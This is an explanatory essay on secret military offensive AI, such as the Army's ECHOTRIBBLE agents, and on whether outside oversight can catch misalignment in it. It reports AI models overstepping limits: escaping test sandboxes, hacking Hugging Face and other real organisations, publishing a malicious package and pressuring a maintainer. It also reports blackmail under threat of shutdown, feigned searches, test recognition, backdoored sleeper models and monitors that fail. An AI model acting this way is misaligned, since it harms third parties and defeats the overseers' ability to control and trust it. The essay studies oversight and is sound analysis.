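# Secret military AI and independent checks for misalignment

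## What secret offensive AI is and how misalignment is normally found

Offensive AI is any AI system built, adapted or used to attack an opponent's computers, forces or decisions. Armed forces and intelligence agencies do most of this work in secret. AI developers have learned that capable models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. They have learned this largely in the open, by letting outsiders test models, publishing their findings and disclosing accidents. People disagree about whether any of this reaches systems whose existence is secret.

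US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's hacking and network defence, is developing AI agents (programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out long tasks on their own) to find and "neutralize" targets on enemy networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, based on papers that the command circulated to possible contractors. In those papers, neutralizing a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Suppose such an agent, running on a classified network, is ordered to disable one server and breaks into a second that nobody named. Its operators and their commander may notice, but it is unclear who outside that chain of command would learn of it, or how.

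### Kinds of attack, kinds of secret system

Hacking is the main case of offensive AI because an agent can do the whole job, since the search, the break-in and the damage all happen in software. According to the national security law site Just Security, US cyber strategy now commits the government to using agents for "disruption" as well as defence. Targeting is a lesser case. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which scans intelligence feeds and offers commanders targeting options "within seconds". Defense One (2026) reported the Pentagon as saying that the software neither selects nor strikes targets by itself. Another lesser case is influence operations, in which a model writes messages or plays invented people to change what an opponent's officials, soldiers or voters believe.

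Public argument tends to run together three arrangements that leave outsiders with very different amounts to go on.

The simplest kind of secret offensive AI is a commercial model running on a classified network. The model is the same, or nearly the same, as the one the company sells to the public, so outsiders' tests of the public version still provide some evidence about it. But outsiders cannot see the instructions the model is given, the tools attached to it, or the logs of what it did.

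An adapted model is a commercial model that the company or the military has trained further, on classified data or for military tasks. Further training changes a model's internal parameters and therefore its behaviour, so a test of the public version is a test of a different system. Whether such narrow training can also cause wider bad conduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment, is a separate question. The contracts released so far do not show whether anyone has trained a leading model on classified data. The nearest thing to evidence of adaptation is a disputed clause. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract file in which the Pentagon sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the file was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government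 lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The clause is therefore decent evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but poor evidence that it received one.

Finally, a government laboratory or a contractor may build a system in secret from the start, with no public version. There is no publicly confirmed example on the scale of the leading commercial models. ECHOTRIBBLE is not clearly an example, because an agent is a layer of software around a model, and the Army could well have put secret software around a commercial one. Smaller efforts do exist. An official at US Cyber Command, the military's joint hacking and network defence headquarters, told Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", though the remark doesn't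 specify what they are building.

### How classification works

Information is classified when the law restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. In the United States, an official assigns it a level based on how much damage its disclosure could do. The three main levels, from lowest to highest, are confidential, secret and top secret, as the German broadcaster DW explains in its account of the Pentagon's AI deals.

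A person who wants access then needs a clearance at that level, which the government grants after a background investigation. They also need a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information has decided that their job requires it. The most sensitive work is further restricted to compartments, which are open only to cleared people on a named access list. Officials "read in" each person on the list, who signs an additional secrecy agreement. A colonel or a government AI tester with a top secret clearance can therefore sit one office away from a compartmented programme and not know that it exists.

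Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, since election makes them eligible, but their staff do, and the executive branch still controls much of what either group hears. It normally reports secret programmes to the committees on intelligence, armed services and appropriations. For covert action the president may, in extraordinary circumstances, restrict notice to eight members: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. For the most closely held Pentagon programmes, the secretary of defense may waive the ordinary report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. A few politicians, often without technical staff present, may then be the only people outside the executive branch who know.

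### What counts as misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and operators intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, and no test score could have shown the difference until the coin moved.

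Misalignment differs from unreliability. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery had the right goal but failed to achieve it. A better battery would have helped, whereas a faster and cleverer coin agent would only have reached the wrong place sooner. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may keep working steadily toward the wrong goal and even resist correction, while an unreliable one just makes mistakes.

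Misalignment is also different from deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty targets. According to Just Security, the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic did not intend this, but the agent did what the attackers wanted, and the fault lay with them.

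The definition of misalignment is a little awkward to apply to offensive AI, because these systems are meant to cause harm. An agent that wipes an enemy server on command is working as intended. It is misaligned if it also wipes a neighbouring server to pursue a goal it wasn't given, or if it falsely reports success. The harder case is scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its aims or abilities from the people who check it.

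### Four ways misalignment comes to light

The best-documented case involved hacking agents, though not military ones. In July 2026, models undergoing internal hacking tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions to their test problems elsewhere.

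Incident reporting, the duty or practice of telling an outside body when a system has behaved dangerously, made this public. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in, on July 16. An OpenAI security alert went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day and acknowledged its part on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic had already disclosed in April that an early version of its Mythos model, told to try to escape a sealed test environment, had done so and emailed a researcher. Fortune (2026) lists this and a similar admission by OpenAI in May. None of these disclosures was especially quick. The agents in the July incident had begun leaving one another unauthorised notes on May 12, ten weeks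 before OpenAI's announcement.

External evaluation means testing by people who do not answer to those who build or use the model. Outside groups and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, test some models before release. Outside groups can also investigate afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, independently investigated the alignment side of the Hugging Face incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI.

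Published research works more slowly but reaches more people, because it tells everyone what to look for. In 2025 Anthropic researchers placed leading models in a simulated company, where each model faced being shut down and found evidence of an executive's affair. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. Because the work was public, critics could challenge the set-up as unrealistic, and the researchers conceded part of the point. Anthropic researchers also trained models to misbehave only when they encountered a hidden trigger. These models passed standard safety tests and still responded to the trigger after further safety training. CNAS argues in its advice to the national security agencies that anyone who buys a model based on its test results has reason to know this.

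The remaining channel is disclosure by staff, ideally with legal protection for those who speak up. It matters when people inside an organisation know something but the information goes no further. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where one team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise this was happening. Of the four channels, though, disclosure by staff has the least evidence of finding misalignment. In the 2026 cases, the disclosures came from companies and a victim.

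Together, these four channels can be called alignment oversight. There is a legal question of whether the US directives of 2026 extend any of them to secret systems, and a factual question of how much outsiders already know about those systems.

### The public record at the end of 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

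The release specifies networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 of the department's grading scheme for cloud systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that Level 5 is the highest level for unclassified data. Level 6 carries secret information, and Level 7 is above it. The 1.3 million users cited in the release are users of GenAI.mil, a Level 5 platform for office work, and there is no figure for the classified networks. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, complained to the defense secretary in July that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and asked for the full texts.

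Matishak found in budget papers that Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million the year after. But Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may keep their AI spending classified, and the military's inventories of its AI systems are also secret, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice study (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

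Most of what is known about actual offensive work comes from press reports, which usually rely on unnamed sources. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a June 2026 Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency. Later that month a US official confirmed to the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found flaws in the government's own classified systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Yet the Pentagon was then expelling Anthropic, which had refused to allow classified use without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies'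 models, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that the commander of Army Cyber Command said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no Army agent was yet free to take risks on its own. The commander was discussing agents that search the military's own networks. The ECHOTRIBBLE papers, which surfaced two months later, describe a plan, so they do not contradict the commander's statement about present practice. However, no outsider can check that statement.

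The fullest documents are the more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They cover the four deals of July 2025 and later amendments. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon in classified and open settings, to help with "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and to forecast the risks of their own products. Of these contracts, only OpenAI's, amended on February 27, 2026, concerns deployment on classified networks. It allows company engineers to work inside military commands. The government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting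 for those companies' classified-network agreements.

That blacked-out section may contain excellent safeguards or hardly any. Other requests have produced even less. When 404 Media asked about a generative AI test that the Air Force had paid for, it received whole pages of redactions, as it reported in *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

### Other states

The public record on secret offensive AI is even thinner for other countries. CNAS notes that China's military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Researchers abroad have learned some of what it buys from its published procurement records, but these do not show how a system behaves in use. The best evidence of Chinese offensive use is the 2025 campaign, which became public only because the attackers used an American company's product and the company noticed. Toh and Ayoub cite faulty AI-generated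 intelligence behind Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. This is evidence of targeting errors, but it reveals almost nothing about how Israel tests such systems or whether any has been misaligned. The United Kingdom acknowledges having an offensive hacking unit, the National Cyber Force, but has published little about the AI it uses. There is hardly any solid public information about Russian systems.

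## The case that secrecy hides misalignment from those who would catch it

A public record this thin cannot show whether any secret offensive system is misaligned. The worry therefore rests more on an argument than on incidents. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People find misalignment largely because many of them look, independently of one another.
2. Secrecy removes most of those people.
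3. The people who remain share incentives and blind spots.
4. An offensive system can do grave damage if it is misaligned.
5. Therefore, serious misalignment could go unseen in the systems where it matters most.

The conclusion is modest, since it would be true even if every secret system in use today behaved perfectly. The premises are stronger claims, and some are better supported than others.

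### Rare faults and many users

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in every 10,000 runs. A secret team that tests it 1,000 times has about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the fault at least once, and would need about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the public uses the same model a million times, the fault appears about 100 times.

OpenAI's researchers have met a real version of this problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2. They put most of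 the error down to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. Sheer rarity is a separate problem. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, they note, is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is again about 9.5 per cent.)

Wide use also exposes common faults that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began flattering users and encouraging their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday early use had made the problem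 clear.

The broadest evidence comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected more than 183,000 AI transcripts that people had posted on X. It found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, including agents that ignored direct instructions or lied to users. Nobody could do the same for a classified network, because its users are not allowed to post screenshots. However, the 698 incidents include behaviour that is only a possible precursor to scheming, people can fake screenshots, and none of the incidents was catastrophic.

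Somebody also has to notice the fault when it appears, which the calculation leaves out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs of the company's hacking tests. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest break-in dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until it searched the logs in late July. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

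A secret team can also learn more from a small sample than the calculation assumes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a bad answer, rather than whether it did so once. Even prompts that look safe often have a small probability of failure. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

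Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They find the prompts that produce the worst responses, search near those for prompts that do still worse, and multiply the probabilities from each stage. If one in ten responses passes the threshold at each of three stages, the failure has a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations.

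Both methods would work just as well in a secret project, but the tester must already know which behaviour to score. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use, while Eshra and colleagues tested only for runaway length and repetition. Better statistics can therefore offset much of a secret team's disadvantage with known faults, but not with faults that nobody has imagined.

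### Number of outsiders or depth of access

How much outsiders can see may matter more than how many of them there are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. It took 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies told it privately about the other two. A small number of people with privileged access therefore reported nearly all the cases. The count is skewed, because METR mostly drew on what such people publish, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. It is still some evidence against the view that catching misalignment depends mainly on having many people look for it.

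Deeper access can also change what people conclude. Anthropic at first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later ran an experiment that would have been impossible with only the transcript. It returned to points in Claude Mythos 5's run, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning.

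Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, which means sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more. The public doesn't have even black-box access to an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE.

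A cleared tester inside a secret programme might have excellent access but lacks the freedom to contradict the programme in public. METR (2026) had that freedom. It used confidential material to review Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

I would be too generous to the first premise, then, to leave it as it stands.

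The argument is stronger if it is limited to the claim that misalignment comes to light when people with deep access look for it and some of them are free to disagree openly. Having many people look helps mostly with rare or unforeseen faults.

### The double black box

Secrecy removes nearly all of the people who might catch misalignment when a government builds its own model, and fewer when it runs a commercial model whose public version outsiders can test. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, says classified settings could make abuse of AI much harder to detect (*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Windows on Theory blog, 2026). He is discussing abuse by officials, but a misaligned agent's conduct would be recorded in the same closed logs.

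Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a "double black box" in Just Security. The outer box is the national security institution, whose classified decisions the public cannot see. The inner box is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. Outsiders therefore struggle to check the officials, and the officials cannot fully understand the decisions they are making.

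The public normally relies on people with access to secrets to stand in for it. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, calls them surrogates. AI weakens each of them in a different way:

- **Legislators** already rely on the executive for information, and AI gives them more to miss. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, explains that they may not learn why an AI weapon failed, or whether AI helped to produce an intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel adds that existing notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run all day.
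- **Courts** must wait for somebody to bring a case, and they usually defer to the executive on national security, as Deeks explained in a lecture that Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports. Judges who don't understand the technology have even more reason to defer.
- **Agency lawyers** can ask a human official for reasons, but it is much harder to learn what an algorithm is weighing or what data a contractor used to train it. In an excerpt from the book, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks argues that power therefore passes from lawyers to engineers, who may have no training in law or policy.

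Even before AI was involved, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and so misdescribed them to the court that supervises them.

Deeks also counts technology companies, foreign allies and state governments as surrogates, but only while the executive needs their cooperation. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows this limit, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

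Deeks is mainly concerned with whether officials act lawfully, competently and accountably, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to misalignment. Outside secret programs, engineers, testers and users have found misaligned models, rather than judges and legislators. Courts and committees can force a reluctant agency to look for misalignment or explain itself, but they can hardly do that if they don't know what to ask.

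The inner box may also be less opaque than Deeks suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning will likely work. This helps whoever holds the logs, but not people outside the institution.

### Shared blind spots

Deeks warns that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink. To see why groupthink would matter, suppose five evaluators each catch a flaw 30 per cent of the time. If they work independently, at least one catches it about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all miss the same things, the group catches it only 30 per cent of the time, no better than one evaluator.

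An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose all five evaluators use a method that cannot detect 60 per cent of flaws, and each catches 75 per cent of the rest. Each evaluator still catches 30 per cent of all flaws, but together they catch only about 40 per cent. Hiring a hundred more people with the same method would barely change that. Adding one outsider with a different method that catches 30 per cent of both kinds of flaw would raise the figure to 58 per cent.

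Nobody has published a measurement of how alike the evaluators in secret programmes are, but there is evidence that standard methods can fail together. When Williams and colleagues asked a model which transcripts came from tests, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations, and labelled only 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test could therefore fool five teams that all use recognisable tests.

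AI checkers may not supply the missing variety. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that different models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Anthropic found a related weakness when it ran new monitoring software on its past incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

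All of this evidence comes from open research, so shared blind spots occur outside secret programmes too. A government could also hire evaluators with very different backgrounds. The premise is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how a programme recruits and organises its testers, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

### The damage a misaligned attacker could do

The Mythos 5 incident gives some idea of the possible harm. While trying to win a hacking exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

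The AI Security Institute, a British government body, saw something similar in its own tests. Scientific American reports that an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute had not expected behaviour that severe.

Deeks worries about a larger, still hypothetical danger, that rival states' hacking tools could clash and start a conflict almost by accident. In Anthropic's incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide their actions. The damage an agent can do also depends on its permissions, and an agent that must ask before every break-in has fewer chances to go wrong.

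Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That should be less reassuring to military users such as Army Cyber Command. It also weakens the calculation about a million public uses. Safeguards on released models block much of the relevant activity, so ordinary use provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it conducts an attack, whether or not training for attack makes misalignment more likely.

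### Lessons that do not travel

Secrecy does harm even if the people inside a programme catch every fault, because nobody outside learns from what they find. The incidents of 2026 show how much others can learn from one disclosure. OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to start searching its own logs two days later, and it found its three incidents the next day. Anthropic then urged other companies to search theirs.

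METR's independent investigation led Anthropic to find a fourth break-in, from January. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff discovered a batch that the first search had missed, and the break-in was in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can study it.

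If an intelligence agency had been running OpenAI's agents, it would probably have made no such announcement. Hugging Face could still have reported a break-in, but Anthropic might not have had a reason to search its own tests.

People with clearances can learn from public research more easily than outsiders can learn from secret work, since they can read published papers like anyone else. But they may still be late in applying what they read. They can't tell from a paper about a public model whether their own adapted system has the same fault, and they can't describe that system to the researchers who wrote it to find out.

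Fewer lessons could also be published. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes a June 2026 order under which the government will use a classified benchmark to judge which commercial models have advanced hacking abilities. A public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, but Hickok points out that under the classified one, even some of a model's developers may not learn the results if they lack clearances. Days after the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to news reports that Hickok cites.

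How much outsiders lose from secrecy depends on whether secret programmes discover anything new. If secret models fail in the same ways as public ones, researchers studying the public models will probably find most of the faults anyway.

### Unreleased company models

AI companies also run powerful models that they have not released, and the public cannot test those either. If secrecy keeps outsiders from detecting misalignment in military AI, it seems to do the same for these models, so the argument may apply too broadly.

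In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside group, test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The industry-wide report did not need the companies' approval.

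This check was weaker than it may sound, because any company could have withdrawn without the public being told, and all of them could redact confidential information. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant. The difference in outside scrutiny between a company's internal model and a secret government one is therefore a matter of degree.

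The difference between corporate and military secrecy is still considerable. A company can invite outsiders to test its models whenever it likes, while a tester who published classified findings without permission could face prosecution. Companies also eventually sell many of their models, which exposes them to the public, whereas a secret weapon may never be released. Victims are also less useful as witnesses. Hugging Face had good reason to report a break-in, but a foreign military that discovers an American agent on its network has little reason to tell the US government and can't easily find out whether anyone ordered the agent to be there.

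The comparison with companies therefore extends the argument to them more than it refutes it. Anthropic was free to search its records and publish what it found, yet took about seven months to discover the January break-in.

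## The case for keeping offensive AI secret and checking it from inside

Defenders of military secrecy can accept that outsiders are good at finding misalignment and still argue that opening offensive AI to them would do more harm than good. They can also argue that the armed forces have the motive and the staff to find the same faults themselves. Some add that most of these models began as commercial products and so have already been tested by outsiders.

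### What disclosure would give away

A hacking agent gets into a network through flaws that the owner hasn't fixed. Publishing a detailed account of how the agent performed therefore shows the owner what to patch and other states what to copy. A software exploit can become worthless as soon as the target installs an update, whereas a missile remains mostly effective even after the enemy has read its specifications.

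The Pentagon has made a broader version of this argument for years. In 2021 it asked Congress to exempt some unclassified documents on military tactics from the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that operations depend on adversaries "not obtaining advance knowledge" of them. *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quotes the request and notes that Congress had rejected similar ones every year since 2015. The Pentagon argued for secrecy only about how forces fight, and promised not to use the exemption to withhold records about acquisitions, investigations or the oversight of contractors.

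Only some findings about misalignment would help an opponent. Suppose testers find that an agent ignores an order to stop in 3 runs out of 500. Publishing that figure would not reveal an exploit. But if they also find that the agent abandons its mission whenever it reads a certain kind of file, an opponent who learned this would fill its servers with such files. A full report on a misaligned weapon can therefore be a guide to defeating it, which is a better reason for secrecy than the general one about tactics. Still, it is mainly a reason to hide the trigger, and much less a reason to hide that the fault exists.

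There is also a case for keeping the tests secret. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then recognise the test and behave well only while taking it. CNAS cites evidence that training models even on researchers' discussions of misalignment contributes to the problem. In the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap* (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli suggests that the government publish the kinds of capability that worry it but keep the details of its classified benchmark secret. That seems sensible, but a company can also keep its test questions private and still publish the results. A secret test also won't help much if its artificial style lets the model tell that it is a test.

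### Weapons that obey

Commanders may lose a battle if a weapon doesn't behave as intended, so they have their own reason to test it. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, argues this in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The title refers to a film in which a Soviet captain switches off the safety features on his torpedoes, and one turns back and sinks his own submarine. The former official concludes that high-quality AI is the safest AI, so soldiers and safety researchers want much the same thing. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly argues that the Pentagon needs systems that stay within their intended use and don't behave erratically.

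Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (*Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). He was explaining why the Pentagon would not write Anthropic's limits into a contract when law and policy already barred the uses that worried the company. His argument is a better answer to the fear that officials will misuse AI than to the fear that AI will depart from its orders.

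*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, offers a more developed version. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the president's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI as a plan to bring testing in-house. Agencies would buy only AI that works reliably, holds up in unexpected conditions, follows the commander's intent and remains controllable if it drifts. Commanders and agency leaders would answer for the results. Nguyen concedes that this standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likes the emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust the present White House to apply it.

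The motive is real, but it works best on faults that a commander would notice. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using the approval of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people watching approved this even though they badly wanted an arm that worked. Better AI isn't always safer here either, because it may only reach the wrong goal sooner, as a faster coin agent would.

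Commanders also suffer only some of the consequences of a failure. If an agent disables the right server and then spreads to a hospital in a neutral country, the mission has still succeeded, and the commander may never learn that the agent spread.

### The commercial base

Outside testers miss little if most classified AI is a public model running on classified systems, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it is. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Classified users would then run something close to what the public was testing at the same time. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that its custom models for classified work had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing"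 as its other models.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and will not supply a "guardrails off" version. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI can update those filters, and OpenAI engineers and alignment researchers with security clearances stay involved. By this account, a classified model has had public scrutiny, and some of the people who made it still monitor it.

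All this is decent evidence about the model the company delivers. The military can then change the model's safeguards, training data, tools or permissions, and each of these changes makes public tests less informative in a different way.

AI companies have already changed their safeguards for government customers. Anthropic built its classified models to "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). According to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE, the Pentagon had pressed companies to provide their AI on classified networks without the standard restrictions on users. OpenAI also says that other labs have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers, though it was defending its own deal by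 criticizing its rivals. Many public tests examine a model together with its filters, so they show little about what the model does when it is free to attack, even though removing a filter doesn't give it new goals.

Training data may be the next part of military AI to become secret. The Decoder, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. A model trained at these sites would differ from the version the public tests.

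Changing an agent's tools or permissions can change its risk even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent picks the wrong server once in every 1,000 attacks, and an officer who must approve each attack catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. The agent will then hit a wrong server once in 10,000 attacks. If commanders drop the approval step to save time, the rate rises tenfold, even though every public test of the model is as accurate as before. CNAS expects pressure to make such changes, because a capable hacking agent is most useful with direct access to the internet. Oktenli, who defends the administration's approach to testing, still wants high-risk tests to cover the system as deployed, including its tools, permissions and network access.

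OpenAI's assurances also have a gap on offensive AI. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which would need a separate deal. The commercial base is therefore much more reassuring for a chatbot that summarises secret reports than for an agent that breaks into computers.

### Who checks from inside

Developmental testers work alongside the people who build a system and check whether it meets its specification. Operational testers then try it with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Both groups can run the system repeatedly and read its logs, so they have the best chance of seeing misalignment. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational tests of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD downsizing operational test and evaluation office*.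 The Senate confirms its head, which gives it some independence from the services whose weapons it judges.

The former official in The Cipher Brief argues that Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, already provides the right rule for these testers. It requires rigorous verification and realistic tests. But its 2023 version exempts autonomous hacking tools, the main case of offensive AI, though the Pentagon issued a separate instruction on testing cyber weapons in July 2026.

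Military lawyers review whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, so an AI agent that strays onto civilian networks ought to fail the review. But the lawyers depend on testers to find out whether it strays.

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and complaints within their departments. They can read classified records and interview staff, so they might well discover that a manager had hidden a bad test result, but they are much less likely to find a fault that nobody recorded. The defense secretary can halt some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told.

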